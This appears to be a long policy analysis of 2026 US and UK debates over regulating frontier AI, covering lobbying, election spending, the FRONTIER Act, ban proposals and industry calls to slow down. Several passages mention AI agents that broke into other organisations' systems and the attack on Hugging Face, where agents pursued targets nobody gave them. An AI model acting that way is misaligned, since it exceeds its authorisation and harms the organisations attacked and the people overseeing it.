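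### The alliances of 2026

Soon after the White House published its framework, conservative groups formed the Alliance for a Better Future to campaign for stricter rules. According to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*, the members include the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The alliance planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 on lobbying and advertising. Its main concern was children's safety, and it accused technology companies of trying to eliminate state protections.

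Unions led another alliance. In the spring, 40 organisations signed a letter to Congress (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). They worried mostly about employers who use AI to monitor workers or make discriminatory decisions about them. The signatories included the AFL-CIO, which is the country's main union federation, and organisations representing screenwriters, voice actors, consumers and civil rights advocates. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaign on AI safety, also signed, and the Future of Life Institute added its name later.

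The letter called for a federal law that would be "a floor, not a ceiling". With that position, the unions and the conservative alliance could both defend state laws without agreeing on what a federal law should say. The safety groups risked little by signing, but the letter's proposed workplace rules would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

Much of the money on the reformers' side came from an AI company. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. In Olson's terms, a single company with a large stake had paid for much of a campaign that might benefit millions of people. The campaign therefore depended heavily on Anthropic's continued support, and the other groups had little to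 replace it with.

In June, two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance, a fund backed by union members, AI safety researchers and progressives, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). In July it had nearly $400,000 on hand, while its main opponent, Leading the Future, had $31 million (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

### The industry's lobby and its election fund

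Trade associations made the industry's case for a single set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that it expected from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

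Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, is a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. By December the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given it $50 million and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, another $50 million, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. It supported candidates of both parties who favoured national AI rules, through a Republican arm called American Mission and a Democratic one called Think Big.

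This approach made sense for an industry that needed votes from both parties, but it annoyed Trump's circle. Someone described as familiar with Trump's thinking called the fund's hiring of a Democratic strategist "a slap in the face". One of the fund's first advertisements promoted a Texas Republican as a "Trump Conservative" and did not mention AI.

Another attacked Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. In June he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher. The fund's opponents spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as the fund spent attacking him, so his defeat is weak evidence that industry money decided the race. Fortune (2026) quotes Lasher telling both companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

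The table shows several of the main contests. The figures come from Fortune, *Dems made Big Tech a foil* by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting.

| Contest | Money from AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th district, Democratic primary | $19 million for Alex Bores from groups that want stricter rules; $8 million against him from Leading the Future | Lost |
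| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican, from American Mission and a related fund | Lost |
| Montana's 1st and North Carolina's 1st districts | More than $500,000 from American Mission for the Republicans Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout | Both lost |
| Florida's 25th district | More than $300,000 from Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, in the primary | Won |
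| Jimmy Gomez's seat in California | $300,000 from Guardrails Alliance for Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who was challenging him | Won |

Leading the Future did much better in the primaries. CNBC counted 25 wins among the 28 candidates it had backed, with two contests still to come. Many of these candidates were likely to win anyway, but new members of Congress may still remember that the group paid for advertisements supporting them.

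In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed election filings for The Intercept. He found that only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts total spending by AI and cryptocurrency funds at $250 million. She concludes that the funds won races they were always going to win, while most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But several Republicans backed by Public First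 also lost, so the industry's losses were partly due to Republicans doing badly overall.

Election results also cannot show whether the spending frightened lawmakers who were never targets into avoiding AI safety. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, thought the fund wanted to "intimidate" members out of taking up the issue at all (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). Still, the donors may have had doubts, since Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million in September.

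Florida's election for governor shows that it can be hard to tell what campaign spending achieves. Leading the Future helped fund a committee supporting the Republican Byron Donalds, according to WYSU (2026). Public First ran advertisements for him too, citing his apparent opposition to preemption, the policy Leading the Future most wanted.

### What voters said about AI

The Democrats won at least 259 House seats, to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In NBC's exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their choice for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. Seventy-six per cent would oppose a new one in their own community (Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict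 data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

A data centre is much easier to see than a model's ability to help someone make a weapon. Some voters dislike data centres because of electricity bills, noise or water use, and might not object to a model trained in another state. Others see the buildings as a symbol of an industry that threatens their jobs. The poll does not separate these groups, so it is weak evidence of how many people voted for rules on frontier models.

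Voters ranked the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy above data centres. The Straits Times' *US midterms* adds that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The Democrats would probably have gained seats even without the AI issue, though it may have decided some close contests. In Texas, for example, Governor Greg Abbott had called his state the "epicenter of AI development" but then promised to stop issuing permits for data centres. He lost to a Democrat who attacked him for the switch.

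A survey cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) provides more direct evidence of support for regulation. It found that 65 per cent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53 per cent of Republicans. Some of the winners had also made AI safety part of their work or campaigns. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House, and Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, had called for a ban on superintelligence.

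### The main bills

The most developed proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to write safety plans and hire licensed outside auditors every six months. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

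The fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted 100 days could cost a company $100 million, a hundred times the maximum in California. In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them.

The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the draft, but many of the groups that wanted stricter rules did not. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called its preemption clause a "generational mistake" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it gave too little protection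 to justify overriding the states. The AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, said any attempt to restrict the states was "not acceptable" (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). The House Democrats' own commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for a productive discussion.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft was split into smaller bills because it covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees could have claimed it. The Science Committee approved its share in July, but by mid-September none of the bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte called this "a frustratingly slow process".

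The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties, including risk plans, audits and incident reports, that vary with the developer's size. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", a power that none of the three state laws on frontier AI grants. But it would stop states from adding their own substantive duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

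On 19 November, after the Democrats' victory, Trahan published an outline of a new version with floor preemption, so that stricter state laws would survive. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

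Her change answers the main objection from unions and safety groups, but it takes away much of what the industry wanted. A developer would have to obey the federal law and any stricter law in Illinois or New York. Some companies might still prefer this to no federal law, because many states might accept the federal rules instead of writing their own. Others would gain little and have no reason to help the bill pass.

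The other main bills range from testing to an outright ban on some systems.

| Measure | What it would do | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require safety plans, audits and incident reports; let the government halt a model in an emergency; block further state duties on these subjects | Introduced in the House in July; sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee |
| Trahan's revision | Add duties on AI that improves AI; let stricter state laws stand | Outline published; full text not released by late November |
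| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Sponsors asked for a Senate vote in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to be able to shut down their systems; let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain disasters | Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to press for it in the new Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Forbid the release of superintelligence; pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists | Introduced in both chambers in September |

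Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They pointed to the AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. Their bill had sponsors from both parties and would restrict development less than the proposed ban on superintelligence, but it still had to compete for Senate floor time.

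Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the most far-reaching bill. It defines superintelligence partly by whether a system can speed up AI research, break into secure systems, or keep running when someone tries to turn it off. Existing systems have broken into other organisations' computers, so the ban could apply quite soon if a few such abilities were enough, but it might come too late if a system had to meet every criterion. The pause on advanced development would affect all the leading companies whichever reading a court adopted, which makes the bill much harder for any of them to support.

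Any of these bills that does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Voluntary promises as a substitute

The White House offered an alternative to binding rules. In early June Trump signed an order for federal agencies to review new frontier models if the developers agreed. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

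The accord overlaps with the FRONTIER Act, so a member of Congress who does not want to vote for the bill can say that companies are already hiring auditors. The accord could also help the bill, because a company that has promised to accept an auditor will find it harder to call audits unworkable.

Two days after the election, more than 50 groups asked the Democratic leaders to choose committee chairs who would reject voluntary pledges in favour of enforceable rules. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that the groups also wanted the chairs to oppose preemption of stronger state laws and refuse money from the industry's super PACs.

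### A bill that did pass

Within a month of the election, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which could make data centres easier to build. It speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects and limits lawsuits against them. The Senate passed it in November by 62 votes to 33 and the House on 1 December by 249 to 176, and Trump signed it two days later. Unions, clean energy companies and fossil fuel groups supported it, while many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*.

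Forty-six House Democrats voted for the bill and 165 voted against it. If those 46 had voted no, it would have failed by 222 votes to 203. The leaders of the party's moderate New Democrat Coalition said the bill would create more than 100,000 union jobs and impose "the toughest restrictions on data centers" (Townhall's *'Huge Legacy Piece for Trump'* (2026)).

They were referring to a rule that makes data centres pay for the new power plants and transmission lines they need. Martin Heinrich, a Democratic senator and co-author of the bill, cited an estimate that data centres would contribute about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, some $35 billion more than under existing policy. UPR's *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms* (2026) also quotes Aaron Weiss of the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, who warned that the law gives the administration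 two years to push through permits for data centres, drilling and mining on public land, while communities have fewer ways to object.

BAAJA is therefore a mixed result for opponents of data centres. It makes the owners pay costs that might otherwise fall on households, but it also removes some obstacles to building. Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, called it a wish list for the fossil fuel industry and Big Tech.

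The law's supporters could expect different benefits from it. Solar and wind companies, like oil and gas companies, got faster approvals and protection against a later administration cancelling their permits. Construction workers could expect jobs. The FRONTIER Act has fewer such benefits to offer, because its duties cost developers money and the public's benefit is a lower chance of disaster. Preemption is the most valuable thing it can offer the industry, but the unions and most of the safety groups refuse to accept it.

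The old Congress passed BAAJA, so the vote is not a direct test of the new one. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that some Democrats who opposed the bill wanted to wait for their new majority and negotiate better terms. But Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, supported the bill, while Hakeem Jeffries, its House leader, voted against it. Data centres had helped Democrats win elections, but the party did not agree on what to do about the projects.

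### The votes in the next Congress

From January, House Democrats can pass an AI bill without Republican votes if they all vote for it, so Trahan does not need Obernolte to get her revision through the House. In the Senate, 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster.

Trump could then veto the bill. He has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and in September he led the opposition to new federal rules, according to the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. Some might come from the Republicans who fought the freeze on state laws in 2025, but defending a state's right to regulate is much easier for a Republican than overriding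 a Republican president to create a federal regulator.

The president may also be willing to sign a narrower bill. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, said in September that he and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing legislation on the most serious AI threats. In the House, more than two dozen members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and advise on incidents.

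Democrats first have to decide which committees will write those bills. Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some future committee chairs are lobbying against it because they want their own committees to handle the subject.

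## Whether a coalition can bind frontier AI developers: the arguments

An AI bill in the next Congress will need votes from members who distrust the industry for different reasons. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders think this distrust can unite left and right. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal interviews, Bannon has backed a plan by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban new data centres. He said he had seen no other issue that so "unites disparate elements of our country". Sanders believed many people on the right shared his concerns, including lost jobs, surveillance, and data centres' use of electricity and water.

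Few legislators have followed them. When the article appeared, before the midterms, Sanders's bill had no Senate co-sponsors, and 14 Democrats supported the House version.

### What the polls measure

Polls give the optimists better evidence. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Nathan Sanders and Schneier, 2026) and *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (Wiblin) cite large majorities of Americans in favor of regulation. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (Ritchie, 2026) and *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* (Mediafax) report even larger majorities in Britain.

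| Country and date | What people supported or believed | Share | Cited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, May 2025 | State and federal regulators should have a role in AI policy | Over 70% | Sanders and Schneier |
| United States, cited after the 2026 midterms | Government should keep AI safety rules even if they slow development | About 80% | Wiblin |
| United States, cited after the 2026 midterms | AI is advancing too quickly | 67% (2% said too slowly) | Wiblin |
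| Britain, reported June 2025 | Government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses serious risks | 88% | Mediafax |
| Britain, December 2025 | There should be a new independent AI regulator | 89% | Ritchie |
| Britain, 2026 | Stronger laws should make AI safe and secure | 85% | Ritchie |

Only the result on slower development involves a trade-off, and none of these results shows which duties people want or what they would give up to get them. A parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about biological weapons could both ask for "stronger laws" but disagree about what those laws should require.

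The polls are also a poor measure of how much voters care. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash against Republicans in the midterms. That is enough to worry a candidate in a close race, but a member of Congress can still vote against AI rules and expect most voters to judge him on something else. A large majority in the polls may not be enough to pass those rules, just as it wasn't for background checks at gun shows.

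Wiblin bases his optimism more on timing than on polls. He thinks Congress could soon pass popular measures such as protecting model weights from Chinese spies, requiring incident reports and protecting whistleblowers. It could put some of them into the annual defence bill, which a president would find hard to veto, and it could question company staff under oath. He doubts this would be enough. Rules that really slowed development would have to survive a veto, and he expects that overriding one would take another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face. He therefore wants supporters to draft good legislation now.

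New York's experience supports him only in part. Reformers had a bill for a 54-hour week ready when the Triangle factory burned down, but the senate let it die that year, although fire-safety laws passed soon afterwards. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid might produce a law on power grids. Supporters of binding rules for AI developers would still have to persuade legislators that the attack was a reason to restrict the training of new models.

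### One opponent, several laws

Sceptics of the coalition point out that its members want different things, so a company or government could satisfy one group and leave the others with nothing.

| Main concern | What campaigners want | A deal that could leave the others out |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Limits on AI that monitors workers or makes decisions about them | Workplace rules, or union jobs building data centres |
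| Children | Safer chatbots and strong state laws to protect minors | Preemption of state AI laws, with a carve-out for child safety |
| Data centres | Lower bills, less noise and water use, and a say over building | Companies pay for their own power or build elsewhere |
| Copyright | Disclosure of training data, consent and payment | Licences between AI companies and publishers |
| Catastrophe | Tests, audits and a power to stop dangerous models, or a ban on superintelligence | Federal safety rules in return for preemption on other subjects |

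Some campaigners already accept such trades in principle. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants states to remain free to regulate frontier models but sees room for federal preemption on content labels, deepfakes and child safety. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophe would lose little by this bargain, but the conservative groups that formed an alliance to protect children would lose the state protections they had joined to defend.

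Opponents of data centres may be the easiest to satisfy separately. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (2026) that local ballots in the midterms included about 45 measures on data centres and about 33 restrictive ones passed, though counts differ. Voters were mostly concerned about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The White House had already obtained voluntary promises from companies to cover some of these costs. BAAJA, the permitting law of December 2026, made data centres pay for new power plants, but neither it nor the promises limit what companies may train there.

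Even the people who fear catastrophe disagree about the remedy. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns in Britain and the United States. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti proposes banning superintelligence while letting other AI development continue, including for defence. Such a ban would not help an office worker whose employer replaces her with an ordinary chatbot. The bill by Sanders and Greg Casar goes much further. According to Landes, it would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years.

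A coalition can still succeed when its members disagree in this way. The EU's AI Act, for example, had separate clauses for several groups. But this approach works best when all the clauses are in one broad bill. In Washington, Obernolte and Trahan had to split their draft among committees, which makes it easier to pass one group's section and drop another's.

### Britain's missing bill

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning the election, Labour planned a narrow bill requiring companies to submit their models to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. Mediafax reported in June 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. They now planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright, an issue on which Elton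 John and Paul McCartney were fighting the government.

The broader bill did not appear either. In March 2026 Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) complained that the government had produced neither a bill nor a consultation some 20 months after announcing its intention to legislate. The institute can still test models if companies agree, but Ritchie notes that it cannot compel them to cooperate or to act on its findings.

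ControlAI organised much of the pressure for a law. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had joined its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025). They included the former defence secretary Des Browne, the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith and Jonathan Berry, Britain's first AI minister. According to Hersey's *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* (2025), they were demanding the bill the government had already promised.

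Support looked smaller when campaigners proposed specific legal wording. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, backed by 11 MPs, that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency (Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the Lords (TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*), but the government rejected the idea. Backing an amendment is a bigger step than joining a campaign, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

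In September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or evade human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill went well beyond the testing that ministers had once planned, although LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) had argued that a ban would keep the manifesto's promise. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban.

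Sobel's private member's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to get much further, because such bills rarely pass without the government's help. Fielden's Ten Hours Act of 1847 also began as a private member's bill, but the prime minister voted for it.

Burnham changed his tone at the end of November, after attackers used AI tools in a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He told a committee of MPs that the world was at a "tipping point" (WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). He promised to chair a cabinet committee on AI and to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he also asked companies to be open about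 risks and to work with the institute. According to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026), he acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough. But by early December there were no reports of a government bill.

Britain is therefore good evidence that broad support for "binding rules" is not enough to produce a law, but weaker evidence that disagreements among supporters are the reason. Ministers delayed the first bill because of Washington and investors, before Sobel had proposed a ban or copyright had become part of the plan.

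### Would rules protect the leaders?

Bruce Yandle applies his theory of bootleggers and Baptists to AI in *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, published in Reason. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license AI systems and could revoke the licences. Microsoft and Google soon also called for regulation. Yandle accepts that Altman may have been sincere, but argues that OpenAI stood to gain if it helped set standards that every later competitor had to meet.

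Yandle also worries about regulators who work closely with companies after a law has passed. They may use "sandboxes", supervised trials of new products, in which each firm can learn what its rivals are developing. He fears the firms would begin to act like a cartel. He thinks conventional rules have their own problems but would at least leave companies to compete.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says that leadership in AI has moved among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. It argues that a company under that much pressure might welcome a costly rule that hurt smaller rivals more, and that large developers can influence the definitions because legislators depend on the industry's expertise. It also argues that safety campaigners' moral case makes it respectable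 for companies to ask for such rules, though it does not accuse the campaigners of bad faith.

A revenue threshold protects the smallest firms but does not remove the advantage of the largest. Suppose an audit costs any developer $5 million a year. That is 1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.01 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. The state laws place their fullest duties on companies above $500 million, so a small start-up would not pay for the audit. A medium-sized challenger would, and the cost would hurt it more than it hurt OpenAI.

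The record since 2023 is too mixed to fit a simple story of regulatory capture. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign against candidates who wanted strict rules. OpenAI and Anthropic later supported the milder law in Illinois, which suggests that R Street is right that companies may accept regulation to avoid something worse.

R Street would rely instead on insurers, voluntary standards and competing private certifiers, which could adapt more quickly than a legislature. This might work for harms that a customer can notice and an insurer can price. It would work less well for a pandemic, because the damage could exceed the developer's assets and most of the victims would not be its customers.

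### The developers who ask for a slower pace

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a group of agents could pursue targets nobody had given them. He feared that within a year a more capable group might take over computers across the entire internet.

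Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei linked the essay's central phrase to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies who also wanted slower development.

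Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but neither endorsed the full plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

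These companies have obvious commercial interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that AI needs regulation but points out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. He thinks the industry should not set its own pace. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the plan would crush newcomers and harm open-source developers. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which gives Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic as a client.

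Whether a slower pace would entrench Anthropic depends on the rule. An agreement among the leading companies could easily turn into a cartel, especially if they also agreed on who could join. But a legal limit on how capable a model can be would restrain the company in front first and let those behind catch up until they reached the limit, so Anthropic would lose part of its lead.

Amodei's later proposals are stronger evidence of his intentions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for federal law on risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and the pace of development. Under these proposals, the government could block unsafe models, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a better one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei also said Anthropic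 had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

He said, in passages quoted by thezvi, that states should be free in most areas to go further than a federal law, and that obeying the law should not shield a developer from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both points. His proposal is therefore much less like the bargain that Yandle describes, though he could still have a commercial motive, since a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff.

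Some employees have gone further than their employers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the Sanders–Casar bill in a statement reported by Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". People who call for a ban on their own industry's main goal are hard to describe as bootleggers. They give the campaign credibility, but not their companies' money or lobbyists.

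Their support also leaves open what the law should do. Casar replied to Amodei's second essay by repeating his own call for a ban (Common Dreams), and Miotti says that slowing progress toward superintelligence would do nothing about the danger of reaching it.

### China, wealth, mobility and speed

Opponents of regulation often say that restraint would let China win. Trump rejected Amodei's call, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The investor Joe Lonsdale, a Trump donor, groups Bernie Sanders, Bannon and the Chinese Communist Party as the "BBC" and says they want America to lose (The Jerusalem Post). British mill owners also warned that foreigners would take their trade. But they feared losing customers, while governments now fear that a rival could gain a decisive military advantage, so the mills' later success does little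 to answer that fear.

Amodei rejects a pause because of this argument. He argues that the United States can slow China down by controlling exports of advanced chips, which gives American companies time for reasonable precautions. Miotti would combine an American ban with international agreements to prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. Both plans eventually need some cooperation from the Chinese government, or a way to succeed without it. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has called pacing an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The two governments have at least agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

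Security fears can also help the reformers. The Jakarta Post argues that once politicians treat AI as a national security issue, they become more willing to restrict it despite the economic cost, and they trust voluntary promises less. A government that fears both a Chinese lead and a runaway American model could therefore support strict controls on who may use a model and strict protections against theft, while still encouraging companies to build more powerful ones.

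AI companies have more money to fight a law than most earlier industries had, and investors expect them to have much more. Karpf cites a report that Anthropic put its potential market at more than $30 trillion. The midterms showed that the industry's money does not guarantee votes. The industry is also divided, so some of its money funds the reformers' campaigns.

Developers' mobility is a more serious problem for a country such as Britain, which depends largely on American models. If Britain sets strict rules, a developer may refuse to sell there. Critics add that a ban would not protect Britain from a virus designed abroad with AI, and might leave the country without the best model for finding a cure.

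Ritchie accepts that this argument has some merit for the worst international risks, but says a single country can still keep out a model that talks to children about sex. He also doubts that staying unregulated guarantees access, since the US government blocked foreigners from Anthropic's Fable model after its release and Britain had no say. A larger market, such as the European Union, has more influence. Data centres are also much harder to move than software, which is one reason campaigners want emergency powers over them.

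In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that political institutions move much more slowly than AI. He writes that in four years, AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Britain's Labour government spent more than two years without producing its AI bill. Wiblin thinks companies might fully automate AI research as soon as 2027, in which case even an ordinary two-year Congress could be too slow.

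Fixed rules may soon be out of date. Legislators can partly address this by letting an agency update the details, as New York did with its Industrial Board and the EU did with its code of practice. But that requires the continuous contact between officials and companies that worries Yandle, and it gives the best-informed companies more chances to influence the rules. An agency with its own technical staff would depend less on the industry, but the American institute that tests AI models has only about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to WSOC-TV.

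### Extinction or electricity bills

The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, argues that campaigners have often chosen the wrong subject, because warnings about existential risk seem remote from most people's lives and the real fight is over who holds power. It wants campaigns to start with data centres, the use of AI to justify cuts to government services, and companies that use personal data to set individual prices and wages. Unions, environmental groups and others are already organised around these issues. The institute points to the Netherlands and Chile, where local activism led to pauses in building data centres.

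Experimental evidence supports part of this argument. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab reported a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and human extinction 14. The results might differ in the United States or after a disaster.

Legislators may respond differently. ControlAI recruited more than 100 British parliamentarians with a campaign about losing control of superintelligence, and few of them needed public protests to persuade them. Wiblin expects "ban superintelligence" to become the main slogan after another serious incident, because it is simple and sounds proportionate to the danger. He thinks the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did the most to move Congress. Both concerned the danger that AI Now considers too remote, but they gave people a specific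 victim and a specific witness.

A campaign's choice of subject also affects the law it is likely to get. In 1833, campaigners for a ten-hour workday asked the public to pity small children, and the government limited those children to eight hours a day, which let the mills keep running. A campaign against AI that talks mostly about electricity prices may win cheaper electricity, while one that talks only about extinction may get a precise bill that too few voters support.

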